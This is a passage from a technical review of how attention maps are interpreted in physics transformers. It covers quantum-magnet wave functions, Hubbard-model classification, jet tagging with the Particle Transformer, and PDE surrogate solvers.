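Here $\Psi_\theta$ is the network's state, $\hat H$ is the operator for the total energy and $E_0$ is the ground-state energy. Apart from sampling error, the network's energy can't fall below $E_0$, so the lower of two energies is always closer to it. On small grids, an exact calculation gives $E_0$ for comparison. For larger grids, *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States* (Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues, 2026) uses the V-score, which compares the spread of the energy with its average. The V-score is zero for the exact ground state and can be calculated without knowing $E_0$.

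The magnet in the 2024 study was the $J_1$-$J_2$ Heisenberg model:

$$\hat{H} = J_1 \sum_{\langle i,j \rangle} \hat{S}_i \cdot \hat{S}_j + J_2 \sum_{\langle\langle i,j \rangle\rangle} \hat{S}_i \cdot \hat{S}_j$$

The first sum covers neighbours along the sides of the grid's squares, and the second covers diagonal neighbours. Both terms favour opposite spins. If $J_2$ is zero, the spins settle into a chessboard pattern called Néel order. Diagonal neighbours on a chessboard have the same colour, so a positive $J_2$ works against the pattern. This conflict, known as frustration, is severe at $J_2/J_1 = 0.5$, where physicists still debate what the ground state is.

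### Three kinds of attention

Rende and Viteritti compared three ways of calculating attention weights. Here $s_{ij}$ is the usual scaled dot product of query and key, and $p_{i-j}$ is a learned number that depends only on the distance and direction between two patches.

- T5 attention, named after a language model, adds the two before the softmax: $\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(s_{ij} + p_{i-j})$.
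- Decoupled attention adds them afterwards: $\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(s_{ij}) + p_{i-j}$.
- Factored attention, which other researchers had already tried on proteins, has no queries or keys: $\alpha_{ij} = p_{i-j}$.

Factored attention uses the same attention weights for every arrangement of spins. The network's output still depends on the spins because the value vectors do.

The table gives results at $J_2/J_1 = 0.5$ for four-layer networks. Energies are per spin, and times are for 5,000 training steps on one GPU.

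| Attention | 6×6 energy | Parameters | Hours | 10×10 energy | Parameters | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | −0.503182 | 184,260 | 10 | −0.497025 | 184,900 | 28 |
| Decoupled | −0.503243 | 184,260 | 10 | −0.497108 | 184,900 | 28 |
| Factored | −0.503216 | 154,980 | 6 | −0.497184 | 155,620 | 12.5 |

The exact energy for the 6×6 grid is −0.503810, and the best estimate for the 10×10 grid is −0.497715. All six networks come within 0.14% of these values. Decoupled attention is slightly more accurate on the small grid, and factored attention on the large one. The table gives only one energy per network, so we can't tell from it how much these small differences would vary between runs, though Rende and Viteritti report that training went similarly from different random starts.

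Factored attention uses 29,280 fewer parameters, exactly the number in the query and key matrices and their biases across four layers. It also takes 40% less time on the small grid and 55% less on the large one. On the 6×6 grid, the three kinds of attention also performed alike in single-layer networks and in the unfrustrated magnet with $J_2 = 0$.

### The maps before and after training

Two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons, so equal energies don't show whether the T5 network uses its queries and keys. Rende and Viteritti therefore plotted the attention maps for both T5 and decoupled attention on the 6×6 grid.

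They used single-layer networks because these are easier to interpret. Patches exchange information only in the attention step, and the step after it can't change how much weight each patch received. In a deeper network, later layers attend to vectors that already mix several patches.

The T5 attention maps for three arrangements of spins were clearly different before training and practically identical afterward. For decoupled attention, the two terms were plotted separately. After training, the softmax term was close to an identity matrix plus a constant, with one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else. The entries of such a matrix depend only on whether two patches are the same patch, so the learned numbers $p_{i-j}$ could replace it. Training had therefore turned decoupled attention into factored attention.

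Comparing the maps from before and after training shows that the architecture allowed attention to depend on the input and that training removed this dependence. The T5 maps are better evidence than the plot for decoupled attention, which averages the softmax term over 6,000 arrangements and would hide any differences between them. However, there are only three T5 maps, and they are compared by eye. All the maps are averages over ten heads, so changes in one head could partly cancel changes in another.

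Such averages can look very different from the maps of individual heads. *Transformer Wave Function for two dimensional frustrated magnets* (2023) plots the weights of a deeper network with factored attention, trained on a 14×14 grid. Some heads attend to every patch, even in the first layer. But the average size of the weights over all heads and layers falls steadily with distance and has the magnet's rotational symmetry, which the individual maps lack. This average also depends on the scale of each head's weights, which is arbitrary because, without a softmax, multiplying them by 10 and dividing the head's values by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

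Even so, the maps in the 2024 study were informative because they led to a testable claim. If queries and keys do nothing in this problem, a network trained without them should reach the same energy, and a clearly higher energy would refute the claim. Rende and Viteritti ran this comparison on the one-layer networks as well as the larger ones. The comparison resembles the uniform baseline that Wiegreffe and Pinter used for text, except that factored attention still learns which positions matter.

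*Holographic Quantum Transformer* (2026), by contrast, relies on a qualitative match. It plots an attention map for the same kind of magnet at $J_2/J_1 = 0.5$ and takes the large weights on diagonal neighbours as a sign that the network has learned the $J_2$ interaction. Repeating the plot at $J_2 = 0$, where diagonal neighbours don't interact, would test this interpretation.

### Does fading correlation explain it?

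Rende and Viteritti also give a theoretical argument, which starts from a magnet with a known solution. In one phase of the Shastry-Sutherland model, the ground state consists of separate pairs of diagonal neighbours. The two spins in a pair are always opposite, and the amplitude changes sign if they swap. Cutting the grid into 2×2 patches leaves each patch with one complete pair and two spins whose partners are in other patches.

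Two heads of factored attention are enough to represent this state exactly. In the first head every patch attends only to itself, and in the second it attends only to one fixed neighbour. This brings the two spins of each pair together. If $a$ and $b$ are the two spins, with up as +1 and down as −1, the network then calculates

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{2} + \frac{\pi}{4}a + \frac{3\pi}{4}b\right)$$

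This is 0 when the spins are equal, 1 when $a$ is up and $b$ is down, and −1 when $a$ is down and $b$ is up. Multiplying these values for all pairs gives the exact ground state. To keep the algebra manageable, Rende and Viteritti left out some standard parts of a transformer and chose the nonlinear step by hand.

In this solution the attention weights connect correlated spins and are zero between uncorrelated patches. The argument extends to other magnets through the cluster property, by which distant parts of a system become independent. If $X$ and $Y$ are quantities measured near two different sites, their correlation $\langle XY \rangle - \langle X \rangle \langle Y \rangle$ shrinks to zero as the sites move apart. If attention weights connect correlated spins, the weights between distant patches should therefore be close to zero whatever the spins are. Rende and Viteritti argue that standard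 attention can achieve this only by setting its queries and keys to zero.

The argument is suggestive, but it doesn't explain the plotted maps. The 6×6 grid has 3×3 patches and its opposite edges join, so every patch touches every other at a side or corner, and no two are far apart. Rende and Viteritti themselves write that the argument may matter little for finite inputs, where weights that depend on the input can be useful.

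The argument about T5 attention also has a gap. A large negative $p_{i-j}$ makes the weight between distant patches almost zero, whatever their queries and keys are, but the network could still use queries and keys for patches that are close together.

Correlations do not always fade quickly, either. In the chessboard state at $J_2 = 0$, spins stay correlated across the whole grid, yet factored attention did as well as the other two kinds. *Design principles of deep translationally-symmetric neural quantum states for frustrated magnets* (Nutakki, Shokry and Vicentini, 2025) describes the ground state at $J_2/J_1 = 0.5$ as long-range correlated too. *Transformer variational wave functions for frustrated quantum spin systems* (2022) introduced a network whose attention weights did not depend on the spin values. On a chain of 100 spins, this network correctly reproduced slowly fading correlations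 at all distances.

The 2022 paper's reason for that design may be the better explanation. It argued that attention should depend mainly on the relative positions of groups of spins, not on which way the spins point. In the energy formula, likewise, the strength of the coupling between two spins depends only on their relative positions. This reason applies equally to small grids and to magnets with long-range order.

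### Queries and keys in other quantum models

Chen, Naik and Heyl (2025), in *Convolutional transformer wave functions*, did find a benefit from queries and keys in the same magnet at $J_2/J_1 = 0.5$. On the 6×6 grid, they compared networks with 7,000 to 8,000 parameters, about a twentieth as many as the four-layer networks above. The energy error was 0.40% with factored attention and 0.33% with queries and keys. The network with queries and keys was also slightly smaller.

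Other design choices mattered more. Adding convolutions, which apply the same small filter everywhere on the grid, to the step after attention reduced the error to 0.23%. A purely convolutional network, without attention, had an error of 0.24%. Chen and colleagues' full design also beat factored attention on the 10×10 grid, but queries and keys were not the only difference between them. Perhaps queries and keys help a small network do something that a larger one can do in other ways. Nobody can tell from these two studies alone, because they differ in both network size and design.

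Chen and colleagues also argue that factored attention is really a convolution rather than attention, because its weights are fixed and depend only on displacement. The convolution's filter covers the whole grid. Nutakki and colleagues show that factored attention and convolution are mathematically equivalent if there are as many heads as features. The attention map of such a model shows its filters.

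Later work on magnets has kept the fixed weights. Viteritti, Rende and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching the Thermodynamic Limit with Neural-Network Quantum States*, note that the weights in trained networks usually shrink with distance, but that this pattern is harder to learn from a random start as the grid grows. They therefore multiply each weight by a factor that decays with distance, at a rate each head learns. This let them model a triangular grid of 42×42 spins, with a lower energy per spin than the best earlier result for an 18×18 grid. A pattern first seen in attention maps thus became part of the design, and lower energies showed that it was useful.

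*Transformer Neural-Network Quantum States for lattice models of spins and fermions* (Rende, Nikolaenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of attention for a chain in which electrons move past fixed spins. Its results agree closely with those of DMRG, a very accurate method for chains. Fixed attention weights can therefore work when particles move, as long as the network attends to positions on a grid.

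Fixed weights make little sense if the items are the particles themselves. *Is attention all you need to solve the correlated electron problem?* (Geier, Nazaryan and colleagues, 2025) models electrons moving freely in a layered semiconductor. Each item is an electron and its position is the input, so attention must depend on the input to respond to where the electrons are. Weights based on the electrons' numbering would be meaningless, since electrons are identical. Without attention, the network reduces to the Hartree-Fock approximation, in which no electron's orbital responds to where the others are. Attention supplies everything beyond that approximation, usually only about 1% of the energy but essential for effects such as superconductivity.

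Similarly, *Neural-network quantum states for the nuclear many-body problem* (2026) describes attention that computes queries and keys from each nuclear particle's three coordinates, its spin and a label for proton or neutron. Whether a model needs queries and keys therefore depends partly on what its items are. The result for magnets is about grids with fixed positions that are all alike. For disordered systems, where the couplings vary from place to place, *Foundation Neural-Networks Quantum States as a Unified Ansatz for Multiple Hamiltonians* (2025) puts no constraints on the attention mechanism.

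### Reading electron correlations from attention rollout

Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, applied attention to a different task. They trained a transformer to tell which of nine combinations of temperature and doping (the share of electrons removed) a snapshot of the Hubbard model came from. Each snapshot shows every site on a grid as empty, spin-up, spin-down or doubly occupied. In the Hubbard model, electrons hop between these sites and repel each other when two are on the same one. The 9,000 snapshots came from simulations of an 8×8 grid at three temperatures and three doping levels.

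To interpret the network, they used attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers together. It first adds the identity matrix, written 1, to each map to represent the information that a layer leaves where it is. For two layers with maps $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$, the rollout is

$$R = (1 + A^{(2)})(1 + A^{(1)}) = 1 + A^{(1)} + A^{(2)} + A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$$

The four terms stand for information that stays in place, moves in the first layer only, moves in the second only, or moves in both. Suppose site a gives site b a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and b gives site c a weight of 0.4 in the first. This route adds 0.2 to a's rollout weight for c, even if a never attends to c directly. The weights in each row of a map sum to one, so Zhang and von Delft read the maps as the transition probabilities of a random process that moves features across the grid.

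Ordinary transformers have a nonlinear step between attention layers, which rollout ignores. Zhang and von Delft removed this step from their main network with almost no change in accuracy. Rollout therefore suits this network better than it suits most, but it still leaves out the value matrices, which matter here. The average vectors for spin-up and spin-down are about 82° apart at the input and 157° apart after the first layer's value matrix. The contributions of two sites with equal weights but opposite spins would therefore largely cancel, while the rollout map would show both sites as important.

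The network classified 83% of the test snapshots correctly. When it was wrong, it usually confused two temperatures at the same doping level. Zhang and von Delft found the rollout maps hard to interpret. They traced the maps' most obvious feature, a concentration on nearby sites, to a bias towards short distances that they had built into the network. They noticed that attention was also spread over many sites, and suggested that correlations in the Hubbard model may extend over long distances and involve many electrons.

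The network's design may also explain the spread. According to the published formulas, the network applies a softmax to the scores, multiplies the result by the distance bias and then applies a second softmax. The inputs to the second softmax are all between 0 and 1, so no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another in the same row. With 64 sites, no site could get more than about 4% of the attention. If the code follows these formulas, the maps would look diffuse however the electrons behaved.

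Zhang and von Delft ran two checks. One used artificial snapshots with a known answer. The left half of each was random, and the right half repeated the left half's columns in a different order. The network had to identify which of six orders was used, or whether the whole snapshot was random. It learned the training examples almost perfectly, and its first-layer attention maps mostly highlighted the matching site in the other half, along with some spurious ones. This check shows that attention maps can reveal strong, simple correlations, but it doesn't validate the Hubbard maps, which show rollout instead of a single layer and come from a network with the added distance bias. The published maps from this check also omit the random class, which would have provided a null comparison.

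The other check was an ablation that replaced the learned attention with fixed weights that depended only on distance. The resulting networks did consistently worse, so learned attention helps with this task. But the ablation removed both the network's ability to adapt its attention to the snapshot and its ability to learn which relative positions mattered. Testing factored attention would separate the two effects, because it still learns which relative positions matter but doesn't depend on the input. If it matched the full network, a single map of learned weights could replace the separate maps for each snapshot.

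## Particle jets: near-binary attention and the small term that mattered

For quantum magnets, attention maps led researchers to find that a network could do without queries and keys. In a model that sorts particle jets, physicists instead studied a term based on known physics, which the model adds to the usual product of queries and keys to compute its attention scores. The term looked too small to matter, but removing it made the trained model perform much worse.

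### Jets and the Particle Transformer

At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, protons collide 40 million times a second. Some collisions create heavy, short-lived particles such as top quarks and Higgs bosons. These decay into lighter particles, which radiate further particles. The result is a narrow spray, typically of 10 to 100 particles, that reaches the detector. This spray is called a jet, and jet tagging means identifying the kind of particle that started it. Most jets come from ordinary quarks and gluons, so a tagger has to find a few interesting jets in a very large background.

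In *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging*, Qu, Li and Qian (2022) introduced Particle Transformer and trained it on JetClass, a set of 100 million simulated jets divided equally among ten classes. One class is the quark and gluon background, and the others are different decays of top quarks and of W, Z and Higgs bosons. Each item in the model's input is one particle in the jet, described by 17 numbers that cover its energy and direction, its type (such as electron or photon) and how far its track passes from the collision point.

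The model also receives the logarithms of four quantities for every pair of particles:

- the angular distance $\Delta$ between them
- $k_T$, which is $\Delta$ times the smaller of their transverse momenta (momentum at right angles to the beam)
- $z$, the smaller transverse momentum as a share of the two added together
- $m^2$, the squared mass of a single particle that could have decayed into the pair.

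A small network turns these four numbers into one number per attention head, $U_{ij}$. The head adds it to the usual scaled query-key score, here called $A_{ij}$, before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(A_{ij} + U_{ij}\right)$$

The model has eight layers of eight such heads, and every layer uses the same $U$. Two more layers then gather information from all the particles to classify the jet.

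Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Parameter Redundancy in Transformers for Jet Tagging*, found that the part of the model that calculates $U$ has only 0.4% of the parameters. But a jet contains many pairs of particles, so using $U$ increases the number of arithmetic operations by about 30%. Physicists would therefore save a good deal of computation if the model didn't need $U$.

### One partner per particle

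Wang, Gandrakota and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Transformers for Jet Tagging*, examined the attention weights of the published model and found that nearly all were close to 0 or 1. They concluded that each particle attends to at most one other. (The weights in a row sum to one, so a particle that attends to no other must attend to itself.)

They then drew the final layer's attention as lines between particles in the detector plane, whose two axes give a particle's direction of flight. For this, they divided each jet into subjets, smaller clusters that roughly correspond to the products of the original decay. In jets from top quarks that decay into a bottom quark, a neutrino and a lepton (here an electron or muon), some heads attended strongly to the lepton. In jets from top quarks that decay into three quarks, or Higgs bosons that decay into four quarks, attention linked particles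 both within and between subjets.

Wang and colleagues made the same plots for a randomly initialised network to test whether training had produced these patterns. They also calculated the share of each head's attention that went to the lepton, or that crossed from one subjet to another. Trained heads were more likely than untrained ones to put all or none of their attention on the lepton, or to have all of it within or between subjets. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the model learns traditional jet observables.

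The comparison is a fairly weak null, though it does show that the architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern. An untrained network usually has small scores and spreads its attention widely, so a sharply focused head will have extreme shares more often, whatever it focuses on. A stricter null would keep the trained attention weights but shuffle which particles receive them. It would also help to compare the lepton with the most energetic particle in the jet, since these are often the same.

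In another experiment, Wang and colleagues limited each attention head to its $k$ highest-scoring particles. With one particle, accuracy fell from 0.861 to 0.770, so the weaker links mattered too. Accuracy recovered to 0.851 with ten and 0.860 with thirty, but jets average 30 to 50 particles, so a limit of thirty has little effect on many of them.

The loss was greatest for jets with several quarks. With one particle per head and the same share of real signals accepted, the model let through about 14 times as many background jets when identifying top quarks that decay into three quarks, but only 2.4 times as many for top quarks that produce a lepton.

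### A term that looked negligible

*Why is Attention Sparse in Particle Transformer?* (Legge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether $A$ or $U$ caused the near-binary weights. In the models trained on JetClass, $A$ was almost always larger than $U$, and often 10,000 to 100,000 times larger. This suggested that $A$ produced the pattern and that $U$ might be dispensable. Qu and colleagues had already trained a version without $U$, and its accuracy was 0.849, slightly below the full model's 0.861.

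Legge and colleagues then zeroed every parameter in the part of the trained model that calculates $U$ and ran the model on 20 million test jets. Accuracy fell to 0.405, well above the 0.1 expected from guessing but far below the accuracy of the version trained without $U$.

The table compares the three versions. Its last two columns give background rejection, which is the total number of background jets divided by the number the model wrongly accepts. The first of these columns uses a threshold that accepts 50% of the real signal jets, and the second uses one that accepts 99.5%.

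| Version | Accuracy | Rejection, top quark to three quarks | Rejection, top quark with lepton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.861 | 32,787 | 15,873 |
| Trained without $U$ | 0.849 | 17,699 | 12,987 |
| $U$ set to zero after training | 0.405 | 79.5 | 2.69 |

To find out how such a small term could matter so much, Legge and colleagues counted how often adding $U$ changed which particle had the highest score. This happened in only 3.6% of computations, but it happened at least once in the model for 85.4% of tokens (the vectors that represent particles).

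These figures are consistent because each token goes through 64 of these computations, one for each head in each layer. With 3.6% of them changed, the average is 2.3 changes per token. If the changes were independent, about 90% of tokens would have at least one.

In at least three quarters of these changes, the new top particle received a weight of 0.8 or more. This follows because only 0.88% of computations were non-binary, which Legge and colleagues defined as having a largest weight below 0.8. In those cases, the head passed mostly a different particle's value vector to later layers.

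### Why size misled

The relative sizes of $A$ and $U$ were misleading because the softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row. Suppose a particle can attend to two others, with $A = (10000, 10001)$ and $U = (3, 0)$. From $A$ alone, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Adding $U$ gives scores of 10003 and 10001, and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. $U$ reverses the result, even though the entries of $A$ are thousands of times larger, because the 10,000 common to both entries of $A$ cancels. $A$ then puts the second particle's score only 1 above the first's, while $U$ raises the first's by 3.

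Real networks can have such offsets. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that a constant bias vector in the keys adds the same number to every score in a row, which doesn't change the output. Any other component shared by all the keys in a jet has the same effect. The ratio of $A$ to $U$ includes these offsets, so it can be huge even when the differences within a row, which do affect the output, are similar in size for $A$ and $U$.

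The published ratios don't show how much of $A$ consists of offsets, so this may not be the whole explanation. $U$ could also be large for a few important pairs, which a distribution over all pairs would hide. But the counts show that $U$ was not always tiny. For a new top particle to have a weight of at least 0.8, its final score must exceed the old one's by at least $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. Since $A$ favoured the old particle, $U$ must have favoured the new one by more than that. Comparing the differences in $U$ with the gap between the highest scores in $A$ would be more useful than the ratio.

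Near-binary attention doesn't need enormous scores either. According to a formula in *Learning Less Is More* (2026), giving one of $N$ items a weight of $1-\epsilon$ requires a gap between the highest and lowest scores of at least

$$\ln\frac{(N-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

In a jet of 40 particles, a score gap of about 8.3 is enough to give one particle an attention weight of 0.99 if the other 39 scores are equal.

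The near-binary pattern may not come from jet physics. *QUEST* (2026) describes how attention scores in large image models can grow without limit during training, and how attention can collapse onto a few items. Legge and colleagues found near-binary attention in models trained on JetClass and on a set of quark and gluon jets, but not in one trained on Top Landscape, a set of top-quark and background jets. In that model, $A$ and $U$ were similar in size.

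The lack of particle types in Top Landscape can't fully explain the difference, because attention was still near-binary in a model trained on JetClass without particle types. The amount of data can't fully explain it either, since the quark and gluon dataset has 2 million jets, the same as Top Landscape. Training several models on each dataset would show whether the difference is consistent.

### Zeroing U and training without it

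The two results are compatible because, as with text classifiers, altering a trained model tests something different from retraining it. The trained network depends on $U$, but a network trained without $U$ can be nearly as accurate.

All four pair features can be calculated from the energies and momenta that the model already receives for each particle. A network trained without $U$ can therefore learn a partial substitute in its other weights, but a network trained with $U$ cannot do so if $U is removed after training. Qu and colleagues concluded that $U$ helps the network make more efficient use of information it already has.

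The fall of 1.2 percentage points in accuracy also understates the benefit. For top quarks that decay into three quarks, background rejection fell by nearly half. Qu and colleagues estimate that doubling the rejection can raise the potential for discovery by about 40%, a gain that would otherwise require twice as much data.

Zeroing can also exaggerate how much a network relies on a component's information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a trained model and need not be neutral. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that such changes can put a network in a state it never met during training, which may cause some of its errors. Here, zeroing $U$ affects all eight layers at once. Replacing $U$ with an average over many jets, or with the $U$ of another jet, would help distinguish errors caused by lost information from errors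 caused by the unfamiliar state.

Esmail, Hammad and Nojiri (2025) removed $A$ instead. Their model, IAFormer, computes attention from pair features alone, without queries or keys. On Top Landscape its AUROC was 0.9870, compared with 0.9858 for the Particle Transformer, and it had a tenth as many parameters. Unlike the fixed attention weights for magnets, its weights still vary from jet to jet because the pair features do.

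*Jet Tagging with More-Interaction Particle Transformer* (2024) combines the two approaches. Its first five layers use pair features alone and the next five also use queries and keys. It reached 0.9868 with about a third of the Particle Transformer's parameters. These results show that the term with the smaller scores can provide most or all of the attention in a good tagger, but they don't isolate the effect of removing queries and keys, because both models have other design changes.

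### What the jet maps support

Legge and colleagues redrew the final layer's maps using only $A$, and the links to leptons and between subjets remained. These links also appeared in the model trained without particle types, which attended to the lepton more often than an untrained network did. The Particle Transformer can therefore pick out the lepton without an explicit "electron" or "muon" label. It must be using the particles' energies and directions, though it may be selecting an energetic particle rather than a lepton as such.

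However, these maps don't show that the model can find leptons without $U$, because the final layer calculates $A$ from the output of seven earlier layers, which include $U$ in normal use. The maps also use pre-softmax scores. If the lines show these scores directly, their brightness partly reflects offsets that don't affect attention.

Wang and colleagues caution that they looked only at the final layer and that the patterns in their attention maps may depend on how they defined the subjets. Esmail and colleagues note that items in the final layer are mixtures of the original particles. Citing Jain and Wallace, Legge and colleagues write that attention maps don't fully explain a model's behaviour. They add that linking the patterns to physical observables will take further analysis. They tested only one size of model, and they don't know what $U$ contributes.

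Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, did some of that analysis on a smaller Particle Transformer with 16 heads, trained to separate top-quark jets from background. They disabled one head at a time in five separately trained copies. One of the two most important heads, in the first layer, attended mainly to pairs of particles that were close together and had a low combined mass, and did so about equally in both kinds of jet. A reader looking for the products of a top-quark decay would probably have overlooked its attention map.

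The model had an AUROC of 0.953 with a chosen set of six heads enabled, compared with 0.979 with all 16. Eight of 200 random sets of six did at least as well, so the chosen set is better than most but not unique.

Rai and Ganguly also used probes to read known jet observables from the internal vectors, including $D_2$, a standard measure of whether a jet has two cores. After they removed the part of $D_2$ that the jet's mass could predict, a linear probe explained 37% of the remaining variation before any attention layer and 77% after the first one. This is more direct evidence than the attention maps that the model learns a traditional observable, because the probe tests for the observable itself and the comparison accounts for what the particle embeddings already contain, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses $D_2$.

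## Equation solvers, diffraction and materials: attention plots as supplementary figures

The physicists who studied the Particle Transformer wanted to explain its attention, but papers that propose a new network for solving equations usually rely mainly on a table of errors as evidence. Attention maps come later, often in an appendix, to suggest why the errors are low. These maps are easier to judge when researchers know what the attention should look like, as they do for a few simple equations.

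### Attention as an integral with a learned kernel

A partial differential equation relates a quantity, such as pressure or temperature, to its rates of change in space and time. A network that solves one takes in a function, such as the heat supplied at each point of a metal plate, and returns another function, such as the plate's temperature. The computer stores both as values on a grid, and the transformer processes each grid point as one item.

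Li, Shu and Barati Farimani (2023), in *Scalable Transformer for PDE Surrogate Modeling*, describe a way of reading attention that suits such data. Column $l$ of the query table has one number for every grid point, so it is a function $q_l(x)$ sampled on the grid. The same goes for the keys and values. If a head skips the softmax and multiplies each grid point by a weight $w_s$ for the amount of space it represents, its output is a standard numerical estimate of an integral:

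$$\sum_s w_s\,(q_i \cdot k_s)\,v_s \approx \int \kappa(x_i, \xi)\,v(\xi)\,d\xi, \qquad \kappa(x,\xi) = \sum_l q_l(x)\,k_l(\xi)$$

The kernel $\kappa$ sets how much the value at $\xi$ contributes to the output at $x$. An attention map is then a picture of the kernel. The functions $q_l$ and $k_l$ are less informative, since a change of coordinates can alter them without altering $\kappa$.

Many linear equations have exact solutions of this form. The exact kernel is called the equation's Green's function, and the attention map can be compared with it.

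### The Poisson equation as a test case

Take a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at temperature zero. If $f(x)$ is the heat supplied at each point, the steady temperature $u(x)$ obeys the one-dimensional Poisson equation, $-u''(x) = f(x)$ with $u(0) = u(1) = 0$. Its solution is

$$u(x) = \int_0^1 G(x,\xi)\,f(\xi)\,d\xi, \qquad G(x,\xi) = \min(x,\xi) - x\xi$$

For a fixed $\xi$, the graph of $G$ is a tent that rises from zero at one end of the rod to a peak at $\xi$ and falls to zero at the other. It is the temperature that a point source at $\xi$ would produce. With grid points at ¼, ½ and ¾, the ideal attention matrix is

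$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 0.1875 & 0.125 & 0.0625 \\ 0.125 & 0.25 & 0.125 \\ 0.0625 & 0.125 & 0.1875 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $f$ is 1 everywhere, the middle row gives a temperature of 0.125, which is exactly right.

A head without a softmax can approximate this kernel by using the sine waves $\sqrt{2}\sin(n\pi x)/(n\pi)$ as both its queries and its keys. At the centre of the rod, one wave gives a kernel value of 0.203 and five give 0.233, compared with the true 0.25. A head with a softmax can't match the kernel because its weights sum to one. If its values are $f$, constant heating gives a constant output, while the true temperature is the curve $x(1-x)/2$. A later part of the network would have to correct this, and the attention map would differ from $G$ even if the final predictions were perfect.

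A one-layer linear model without a softmax would be easy to check. On a grid of $N$ points, $N$ linearly independent heating patterns are enough to determine the matrix, so a model that solves all of them must have learned $G$. But if the training data contain only smooth patterns, such as sums of the first ten sine waves, they don't determine how the model handles sharper ones. Its map may then look wrong even though the model solves every case like those it was trained on.

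In a deep model, the data determine only the combined effect of the layers. If two linear layers have matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, training requires only that $A_2 A_1 = G$, which infinitely many pairs satisfy. One matrix could be the identity and the other $G$, or both could equal the square root of $G$, which on a fine grid has a sharp ridge along the diagonal where $G$ has only a gentle peak. Real solvers also have skip connections, several heads and nonlinear steps, so no single map need resemble the Green's function. To compare a deep solver with $G$, a researcher can add a small bump of heat to an ordinary input and plot the change in the final output, which should be the tent.

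### Diffuse attention in LaMO

*Latent Mamba Operator for Partial Differential Equations* (Tiwari, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) introduced a solver called LaMO. Its closest rival was Transolver, a transformer published a year earlier by Wu and colleagues. Both compress the points of a mesh into a smaller set of tokens, let the tokens exchange information, and spread the result back over the mesh. Transolver uses attention for the exchange, while LaMO uses a state-space model, which processes the tokens in order, forwards and backwards, and keeps a running summary.

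LaMO had lower errors on all six benchmarks. Its error was 0.0041 compared with 0.0053 for air flowing past an airfoil, and 0.0460 compared with 0.0957 for turbulent flow governed by the Navier-Stokes equations.

A state-space model has no attention weights, but multiplying out its steps gives a similar table of how much each token contributes to every other. The paper's appendix plots these "hidden attention matrices" for every layer, next to Transolver's maps, on the airfoil benchmark and a benchmark of stress in elastic materials. Transolver's weights were concentrated on a few tokens, while LaMO's were more spread out. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that LaMO has a better representation, with more diverse tokens.

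The spread of an attention map is a poor guide to how diverse the tokens remain. A map is as concentrated as it can be both when every token attends only to itself, which keeps the tokens different, and when every token attends to the same one, which gives them all the same output. Perfectly even attention also gives them all the same output. In addition, LaMO's matrices involve no softmax, so their entries can have any sign or size, and how diffuse they look depends partly on the colour scale.

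Tiwari and colleagues also plotted the similarity between tokens in each layer, which was lower in LaMO. This measures diversity more directly, and the similarity could have turned out to be higher. But it doesn't show that diversity is the reason for the lower errors. The paper's ablations vary settings such as the number of tokens and the direction in which the model reads them, but none changes diversity alone. One test would be to flatten Transolver's softmax, retrain the model and see if the error falls. Another would be to plot token similarity for Navier-Stokes flow, where LaMO's advantage was greatest, at 52%. If diversity explains the advantage, the difference in similarity should also be greatest there. The published plots cover only two benchmarks, with gains of about 22%.

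### Learned slices in METRO

In *METRO* (2026), Koren, Hofmann and Kissas find nearly the opposite fault with Transolver, that its attention is too spread out and overlapping. They looked at a different table, the one that assigns mesh points to tokens, which they call slices. Transolver scores each point by the dot product of its feature vector with a learned vector for the slice. METRO replaces this with a distance from a learned centre $\mu_g$:

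$$S_{ng} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_{gk}\,(x_{nk} - \mu_{gk})^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \log P_{gk}$$

Here $x_{nk}$ is feature $k$ of point $n$. The learned numbers $P_{gk}$ let slice $g$ be narrow along some features and wide along others.

Koren and colleagues plotted 64 slices each from Transolver and METRO for Darcy flow, in which a fluid seeps through a porous material. Most of Transolver's slices looked like the same round blob in the middle, while METRO's covered different regions with little overlap. In a late stage of a Navier-Stokes flow, Transolver's slices covered the whole area, while METRO's stayed local. The researchers infer that METRO's slices are less redundant and follow separate features of the flow.

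Another experiment in the paper tests redundancy better. If most of Transolver's slices were copies of one another, removing many of them should increase the error only slightly. The table gives the errors on Darcy flow for models trained with different numbers of slices.

| Slices | Transolver | Transolver with METRO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0096 | 0.0054 |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0048 |
| 32 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |
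| 64 | 0.0059 | 0.0045 |
| 128 | 0.0054 | 0.0043 |
| 256 | 0.0050 | 0.0043 |

Transolver kept improving up to 256 slices, so the extra slices helped even though they looked alike. METRO does use its slices more efficiently, since it needs only eight to match Transolver with 128. The table supports the paper's claim about efficiency, but contradicts the near-total collapse that the picture suggests.

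It is less clear that the lower error comes from separate, local slices. For airflow around airfoils, METRO's error in the surrounding air was 0.0014. Forcing each slice to have the same width in every direction raised the error to 0.0023, and also removing the squared distance raised it to 0.0049. These ablations show that the new score helps, but they don't measure overlap between slices. When Koren and colleagues added METRO to LaMO, the error rose slightly on both problems they had illustrated, from 0.0064 to 0.0071 for Darcy flow and from 0.1010 to 0.1027 for Navier-Stokes.

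The explanation also fits quite different plots. Elsewhere in the paper, Koren and colleagues argue that a good slice can gather distant regions with similar physics, such as the air around both side mirrors of a car. A compact slice would then count as local, and a scattered one as a grouping of similar flows. If they had stated a limit on overlap before making the plots, the plots could have counted against the explanation.

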